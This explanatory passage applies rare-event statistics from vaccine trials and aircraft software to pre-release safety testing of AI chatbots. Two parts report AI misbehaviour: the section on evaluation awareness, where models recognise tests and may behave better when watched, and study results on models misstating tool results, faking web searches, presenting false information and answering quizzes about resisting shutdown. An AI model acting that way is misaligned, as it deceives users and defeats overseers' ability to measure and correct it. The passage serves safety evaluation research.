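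Waiting a few weeks would have been an easier way to learn more. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for ages 12 to 15 in May 2021, and by June the American reports showed how much the risk depended on age, sex and dose. Regulators could have delayed second doses for boys until then. The delay would have led to some extra infections in an age group that rarely became seriously ill, but also some extra spread to older relatives.

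Blood tests might have made a much smaller trial useful. Doctors diagnose myocarditis when a patient has symptoms, but a milder injury could raise troponin without causing any. Suppose such injuries were 100 times as common as diagnosed myocarditis. A trial that took blood from 1,000 vaccinated boys aged 16 and 17 a few days after the second dose would find about ten boys with these injuries. A placebo group would show how many teenagers have raised troponin for other reasons, such as hard exercise. Researchers still wouldn't know whether the ten boys had lasting harm, but they would have had a reason to look for myocarditis before millions of doses were given.

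Doctors already knew in 2020 that the smallpox vaccine could inflame the heart, so there was some reason to check for this in the COVID-19 trials. They had no such clue for TTS. Janssen could have measured platelets in all its volunteers, but a drop in one or two people would have meant little without the PF4 antibody test, which nobody yet had a reason to order.

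## How common an AI failure must be for pre-release tests to find it

Companies that make AI chatbots test each new model before releasing it, much as vaccine makers run trials before authorisation. The model is the program that writes the chatbot's replies. Testers send it thousands of messages and check the replies for failures, such as lying to the user or helping with a crime. If the public then has a billion conversations with the model, a failure that affects 1 conversation in 100,000 will happen about 10,000 times.

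The arithmetic of rare vaccine harms carries over if each test conversation takes the place of a vaccinated person.

### What a clean test rules out

If testers find no failure in *n* conversations, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, by the rule of three. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying a language model's failure rate by its expected number of uses to estimate how many failures will occur after release. The table does this for a billion conversations. The last two columns show the chance that a test of each size would include at least one case of a rare failure.

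| Clean test conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that could follow in a billion conversations | Chance of catching a 1-in-100,000 failure | Chance of catching a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Whether 3,000 failures are tolerable depends on how harmful they are. A company could accept 3,000 tasteless jokes, but probably not 3,000 sets of working instructions for a weapon.

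AI testers have a large advantage over vaccine researchers, who usually need a placebo group to show what caused an illness. When a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the transcript shows that the explanation came from the model. Testers therefore need one case instead of six, and 300,000 conversations give them a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

The advantage disappears when testers want to know whether a new model is worse than the old one, because the old model then acts as the placebo group. If the old model fails once in 100,000 conversations, testers need about 2.35 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one fails twice as often.

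Many AI tests can rule out only failures much more common than this. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the zero-failure calculation to certify programs that control simulated robots. Its standard is a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, which takes 45 trials without a failure, 77 with one failure or 105 with two. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 230,000 trials without a failure.

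Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful replies. If none of the replies is harmful, 299 prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, so the popular AdvBench set, which has 520, is large enough for common harms. But it can barely distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, because 520 prompts with no harmful replies multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Even 100,000 such prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate, relative to one half as large, if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

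Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a tester draws harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If this tester tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative, because a tester who succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and acceptable models learns nothing from failing. In practice, nobody knows these percentages for the worst harms, because measuring them would require models already known to be dangerous.

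The rule of three also assumes that the conversations are independent. If testers run 1,000 prompts a hundred times each, they get 100,000 replies, but if a failure depends on the exact prompt, they have run only 1,000 independent tests for it. The failure rate on their prompts may also be very different from the rate in ordinary use.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and trains. A commonly quoted standard for airliners allowed less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even under this standard, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft had about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

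Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a period of perfect operation can justify. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability, they calculate that

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failing, it must first run a billion hours without failing, which takes about 114,000 years. If a chatbot has no failures in a million test conversations, the chance that it will have none in the next billion is about 1 in 1,000.

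This formula assumes that, before testing, every failure rate is equally likely. A developer might reasonably object that its product is better than this assumption implies, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that good evidence from outside the test can justify more confidence. But in one of their examples, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe the claim before the test starts.

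They also doubted that a good record with earlier products could supply the missing evidence. If all *n* earlier products have met the standard, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) of doing so. After five safe models, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of being safe. Even that figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if a company is releasing it for its new capabilities.

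Fixing faults as testers find them helps less and less, because common faults appear first and rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long run without failures to be sure that it hasn't.

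NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using the formula that gives a vaccine trial's chance of seeing at least one case. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

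Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than people use them. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. This exception partly applies to chatbots, because a company can run thousands of identical copies day and night. But a test conversation takes about as much computing as a real one, so testing as many conversations as the public has in a year would cost about as much as running the chatbot for that year. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

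Driverless cars are a more familiar example. In the United States, about 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The rule of three gives the same number. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

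By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. That ruled out only fatality rates more than about 200 times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods besides test driving, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) criticised RAND and two car companies for using the normal curve, which fits small counts poorly, to estimate how many miles it would take to prove that automated cars are safer than human drivers. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula.

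### OpenAI's simulated releases

Even a large test can mislead if its conversations differ from those that users will have. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried to solve this problem by testing new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called *deployment simulation*.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply against a written description of one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for that misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks replies from real conversations, so the researchers can see how accurate the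 forecast was.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with the newest model, GPT-5.4. The data came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their conversations. It excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

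The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. About half were types of forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They replaced these on 20 April after improving the simulation. The model was already public by then, but they did not look at the real outcomes until 21 April.

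Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, from GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably reflects lasting differences in how common the categories are. Models present false information as true far more often than they praise extremists, and a forecaster who knew only that would get a high correlation.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation failed a harder test, which was to beat the assumption that nothing would change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

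| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
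| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The scoring method gives most weight to categories with many cases. The simulation did very well on misstated tool results and badly on false information, and these results almost cancelled out in the final score. An earlier analysis was more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20), partly because someone had copied the previous model's rate of false information as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the mistake, which had favoured their method.

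The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. It came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. The difficult prompts are still useful for testing how a model behaves under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often users will see a failure.

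The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Over a billion replies, that would be 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which kept the model and the kind of user the same. The largest errors remained, so differences between the simulation software and the real ChatGPT caused most of the problem. They estimate that if the software had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main mismatch they suspected. Their explanation is plausible, but the next set of forecasts will be a better test of it.

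The study also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on the list. The researchers predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's real conversations, or 1 in 35,000, and their audit of 700,000 conversations found none. The rule of three would put the limit at 1 in 233,000. The researchers chose a more cautious limit because they assumed that the audit would detect a new pattern only after ten cases. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% total risk of missing any of them. Each kind could therefore have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires about 20 expected cases in 700,000 conversations, or 1 in 35,000.

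A new misbehaviour just below that limit could still occur 28,000 times in a billion conversations. TTS after Janssen's vaccine was more than seven times rarer than the limit, at 3.8 reported cases per million doses. The assumption that the audit never overlooks a pattern with ten cases is also largely untested. The main evidence for it is an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies, done after the model's release, that would have discovered calculator hacking if it had been done before.

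Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss very rare failures. In their example, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of producing it.

Some models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. Researchers can't simply replay an agent's past sessions, because the files and websites have changed since, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. So for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second AI model simulated the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was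 11.6%.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the study also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large problem in ordinary chat.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

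A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test conversations, then only 1,000 out of 100,000 show its ordinary behaviour. If the test finds no failures, the upper limit on the model's ordinary failure rate is therefore 1 in 333, rather than 1 in 33,000.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable the tests were by showing transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The usual signs of a test were exam-style questions and instructions to produce a file with a particular name.

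The model may have thought about being tested less often than the 99% figure suggests, since the copy was asked directly and could read the whole transcript. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of honesty and obedience, depending on the group of tests, the model wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being supervised or scored in 62% to 76% of samples from these tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

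The simulated conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones. On all three measures, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations. This is a strong argument for deployment simulation, even where its forecasts are no better than last year's numbers. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and these measurements can't show how often that happens.

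### False alarms and missed failures

Nobody can read a million conversations carefully, so testers use AI graders, which make mistakes. When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms makes the estimated failure rate much too high. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The grader will flag about 100 harmless conversations for each real failure, so a developer who trusted it would put the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high.

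Websites that measure forbidden posts have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, runs every day. If *θ* is the true share of violations, *r* the share of violations that the grader catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

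share flagged = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

At a true share of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false alarms. If the company knows *r* and *f*, it can also solve the equation for *θ*:

*θ* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same kind of correction for tests of AI models. The correction works well when failures are fairly common, but for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, testers would have to know the false-alarm rate, *f*, to within about 0.001 percentage points. If they measure *f* on *m* harmless conversations, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*f* ÷ *m*). With *f* at 0.1%, they would need about 38 million harmless conversations that people had already checked.

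Having people read what the grader flags is much easier. In a test of a million conversations, a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms and flag up to ten real failures. One person could read them all in a week, at two minutes each. A billion real conversations would produce a million false alarms, too many for this to be practical.

A second AI grader could reduce the number of false alarms further. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. But Littlewood and Strigini explained that this rarely works so well for software, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two AI graders are likely to misjudge the same strange conversations, such as one in which a novelist asks for a convincing villain.

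OpenAI's graders flagged only 4.6 replies per 100,000 for extremism and 3.7 for unsafe advice about self-harm. Even if every flag was wrong, their false-alarm rates in these categories were below 0.005%, far less than 0.1%. But Williams and colleagues don't report how many flags were wrong, and with rates this low, a few mistakes per 100,000 replies would matter. They also used the same graders for the forecasts and the outcomes, so consistent mistakes would make the two agree better than the true rates did.

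Missed failures are harder to correct for than false alarms, because reading the flagged conversations doesn't reveal them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI grader that checked agents handling customer transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people identified. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, although there were real failures. The formula for correcting the share flagged doesn't help there, because no adjustment to a count of zero can show how many failures the grader missed.

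If testers know that a grader catches a share *r* of failures, they can adjust the rule of three to 3 ÷ (*r* × *n*). A million conversations without a flag would rule out failure rates above 1 in 333,000 with a perfect grader, but only rates above 1 in 67,000 with one that catches a fifth of failures. To measure *r*, however, testers need examples of the failure to show the grader, and if nobody has seen the failure, they would have to invent them. A grader that catches the invented examples may still miss the real failure.

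## Forecasting AI failures rarer than the test sample

AI testers can repeat a test on the same model, whereas doctors can give a volunteer a first dose only once and so can't count how often it would cause that person a clot. A model starts each test conversation afresh, so a tester can send it the same prompt (the text it has to answer) many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so the replies differ, and the share that go wrong is an estimate of how risky the prompt is.

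Testers can also read the probabilities behind those random choices. A model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a 1 in 8 chance, the model will write that sentence about once in a billion replies, and the tester can learn this from a single run. But this works only for an exact wording, and there are usually many ways to phrase a dangerous answer.

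Testers can also pick dangerous prompts on purpose, or make the model more dangerous, and then correct the estimate to account for this. These methods can sometimes estimate failure rates far lower than an ordinary test could measure, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

### Sampling one prompt thousands of times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training). When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B with 0.3%. When each model gave 10,000 random replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%.

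Another AI model judged the replies, so some of this increase may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, a request that never produced a harmful reply would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. But 82% of the requests to Olmo received no flags, which would be very unlikely if the false-alarm rate were much above 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms alone would lead to flags on only about 18% of the requests to Llama. Unless the judge was much less reliable on Llama's replies, most of the increase was real.

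A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Testers learn more from this probability than from a single reply, because a prompt that produces a failure once in 1,000 replies and one that does so once in a billion will both usually pass a single test.

### Extending a line beyond the test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used elicitation probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their method has four steps and uses natural logarithms throughout.

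1. Take a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p*. It is −2.22 for a prompt that fails once in 10,000 replies, and −0.83 for one that fails once in ten.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, work out the share *S* of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a* × score + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
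4. Among *n* prompts, expect about one in the top 1/*n*. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives −log *n* = *aQ* + *b*, so the forecast for the highest score is *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*. Convert it back with *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record floods and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, in which the share of values above *x* is 1 − e^(−*ε*), where *ε* = e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*) and the constants *μ* and *β* set the distribution's position and spread. When *x* is large, *ε* is tiny and the share almost equals *ε*, so the logarithm of the share is close to −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line in *x*.

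They expect this type by analogy with training. AI models' prediction errors fall in a regular way as training increases, and trying more prompts to find the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reasonable motivation, but it doesn't prove that the line will stay straight.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The tenth-riskiest fails in 0.01% of replies and the riskiest in 0.3%, so their scores are −2.22 and −1.76. The shares of prompts at least as risky as each are 10 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the logarithms of those shares are −4.61 and −6.91. If the points for the ten riskiest prompts lie on one line, its slope *a* is −2.30 ÷ 0.46 = −5.0, and *b* is −15.7. For 100,000 prompts, log *n* is 11.5, so *Q* is −0.84 and *p* is about 10%. The table extends the same line.

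| Number of prompts | Forecast failure rate of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% |
| 1 million | 23% |

No prompt in the test failed more than 0.3% of the time, but the tester can expect users to find one that fails 10% of the time. This forecast depends heavily on the few prompts used to make it. If the riskiest prompt had failed 0.1% of the time instead of 0.3%, a line through it and the tenth-riskiest prompt would have put the forecast for 100,000 prompts at 2%.

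Testers can use the same line to forecast what share of prompts will fail more often than some threshold. They can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single reply. If *p* is a prompt's chance of failing, this is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all prompts. It can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, testers should expect about ten failures.

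### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used Claude models from 2024, so they are a useful test of the method but provide little evidence about how safe today's models are. Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had another model write 100,000 prompts about each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts would be. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

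The line's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of 250, for the baseline. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer would have no obvious way to tell whether its own forecast was one of them.

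The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast that is too low could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The line's average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved.

To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use by sampling 100 to 500 replies to each prompt and checking whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This is much smaller than in the other experiments, but the riskiest prompts here had much higher failure rates, which left less room for errors of many orders of magnitude. It is fairer to compare the forecasts with the simple assumption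 that the riskiest prompt in the test would remain the riskiest, which was wrong by a factor of about 3.

The method also worked fairly well when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues used another model to help them write about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting a shutdown. The line's average error was 0.06, half that of the baseline. Choosing a quiz answer is quite different from resisting a shutdown, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers may not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended situation.

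The forecasts also helped testers with a fixed budget choose between many prompts written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the option that found the riskier prompt in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

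The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could do this, since it requires only somewhat more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the further the line is extended, the more a small error in its slope distorts the forecast, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale.

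### Testing the dangerous cases more often

In *stratified sampling*, testers divide conversations into groups and test some groups more heavily than their share of real use. Suppose 1% of conversations are about chemistry, and the model gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 of these and never elsewhere. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 on chemistry and would probably find nothing. If testers choose 5,000 chemistry conversations and 5,000 others, they can expect five failures. They then weight each group by its real share:

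1% × (5 ÷ 5,000) + 99% × (0 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

Without this correction, the estimate would be 5 in 10,000, or 50 times too high.

The disadvantage is that testers learn less about the other conversations. By the rule of three, testing 5,000 of them rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,700, whereas the random test, which included 9,900, would have ruled out rates above 1 in 3,300. Stratified sampling works very well when testers correctly identify the risky conversations, but otherwise it is worse than random sampling.

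*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the ideal design would sample only the cases that fail, which nobody can identify in advance. Testers have to use clues instead. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several ways to do this for models that work with code, including grouping cases by a risk score. Pinterest also uses a risk score to sample posts. Dobi and colleagues warn that if the AI grader makes more mistakes on high-risk posts, error rates measured on a convenient set of examples will give the wrong correction for those mistakes.

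*Importance sampling* extends this idea to individual prompts or replies. Testers draw from an altered source in which failures are common, and give each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original source divided by its probability under the altered one. If *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

failure rate = average of *h* × (original probability ÷ altered probability)

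Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 100,000 times, and an altered copy gives it once in ten. Each harmful reply from the copy then has a weight of 1 in 10,000. If 500 replies from the copy include 50 harmful ones, the estimated rate for the original model is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling of 500 replies from the original would almost certainly find no harmful ones.

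Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by *activation steering*. They recorded the model's internal numbers, called activations, while it processed harmful and harmless examples, then added the average difference to the activations as it wrote. Adding too much produces replies that the original model would almost never write, so they searched for a mixture of the two models that gave stable estimates. The results generally matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would contain an average of 0.05 cases.

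The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would reply harmfully rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. This example is extreme, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were not unusual. A very low elicitation probability for one prompt therefore gives little assurance about a similar prompt from another user.

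### When the altered copy misses a route to failure

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly misleading. Suppose the model in the example has two kinds of harmful reply, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Steering makes the first kind common and leaves the second as rare as before. In 99.5% of tests, the copy's 500 replies will include none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, one will appear with a weight of 1, making the estimate about 100 times too high. These errors cancel over many tests, but a developer who runs one test will probably see a stable figure that is too low.

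Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce a failure more often. If a few replies dominate the estimate, the method keeps the copy closer to the original. They tested it on more than 300 rare events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose true probabilities they could calculate separately. In one set of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

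These results are impressive, but the models were old and small, with at most 2.6 billion weights, and many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token. Yang and colleagues point out that Angell's method needs examples of the failure to build its altered copy, and finding them can be as hard as the original problem. Their own method needs no examples, but it does need a mathematical signal that steers training towards the failure, so a tester still has to know what to look for.

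*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model, so it doesn't require training an altered copy. The method starts many replies and repeatedly shifts computation towards the partial replies that seem most likely to end in failure. If the early signs of failure are misleading, the computation will go to the wrong replies.

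### Estimating without finding a failure

Most of these methods have to produce some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether this is always necessary. They called the general problem *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate, from a model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive, how often its output will have some property, even one too rare to appear in a random sample.

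They tested very small models, with one to four layers, on eight kinds of artificial input, such as random sequences of English words. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as its top choice for the next token. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model. They chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

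Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another recorded the activations just before the model chose a token and split each record into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

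Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a case where importance sampling would fail. If a model scrambles its input with a secure code, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input, so its estimate of the rate would be zero. Someone who understood the code could still estimate the rate easily, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

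In principle, this second approach could estimate the risk from a trigger that nobody can find, but it is a long way from doing so in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, in similar small models, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu proposed reaching the rare event in stages. If six stages each have a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the next, the whole path has a probability of 1 in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure. Their method was often more accurate, but recombining activations did better when the scoring heavily penalised estimates that were too low. A company worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

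### Where the forecasts break down

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight-line forecast. The first is that the line stays straight up to the number of prompts expected after release. If the scores in the earlier example followed a bell curve through the same two points, the riskiest of a million prompts would fail 12% of the time instead of 23%. The forecast would then be too high, which is fairly harmless, but other distributions have longer tails and would make it too low. As the title of *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) suggests, testers can't easily tell from a small sample which kind of distribution they have.

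The second assumption is that the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them contains no information about the phrase. A million real prompts would include about ten with the phrase, each with a 90% failure rate, but the forecast for the riskiest prompt would still be 23%.

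Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts for unseen prompts and got good results, but their experiment largely avoided this problem. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set. Nearly every request therefore had rewordings in both sets, so the deployment prompts had new wording but hardly ever a new subject.

A change in the users can also invalidate a forecast. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, and they note that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Stratified sampling can partly solve this. If chemistry conversations grow from 1% of use to 3%, testers can give the chemistry results more weight without running a new test, but they can't do this for a group of users they never sampled.

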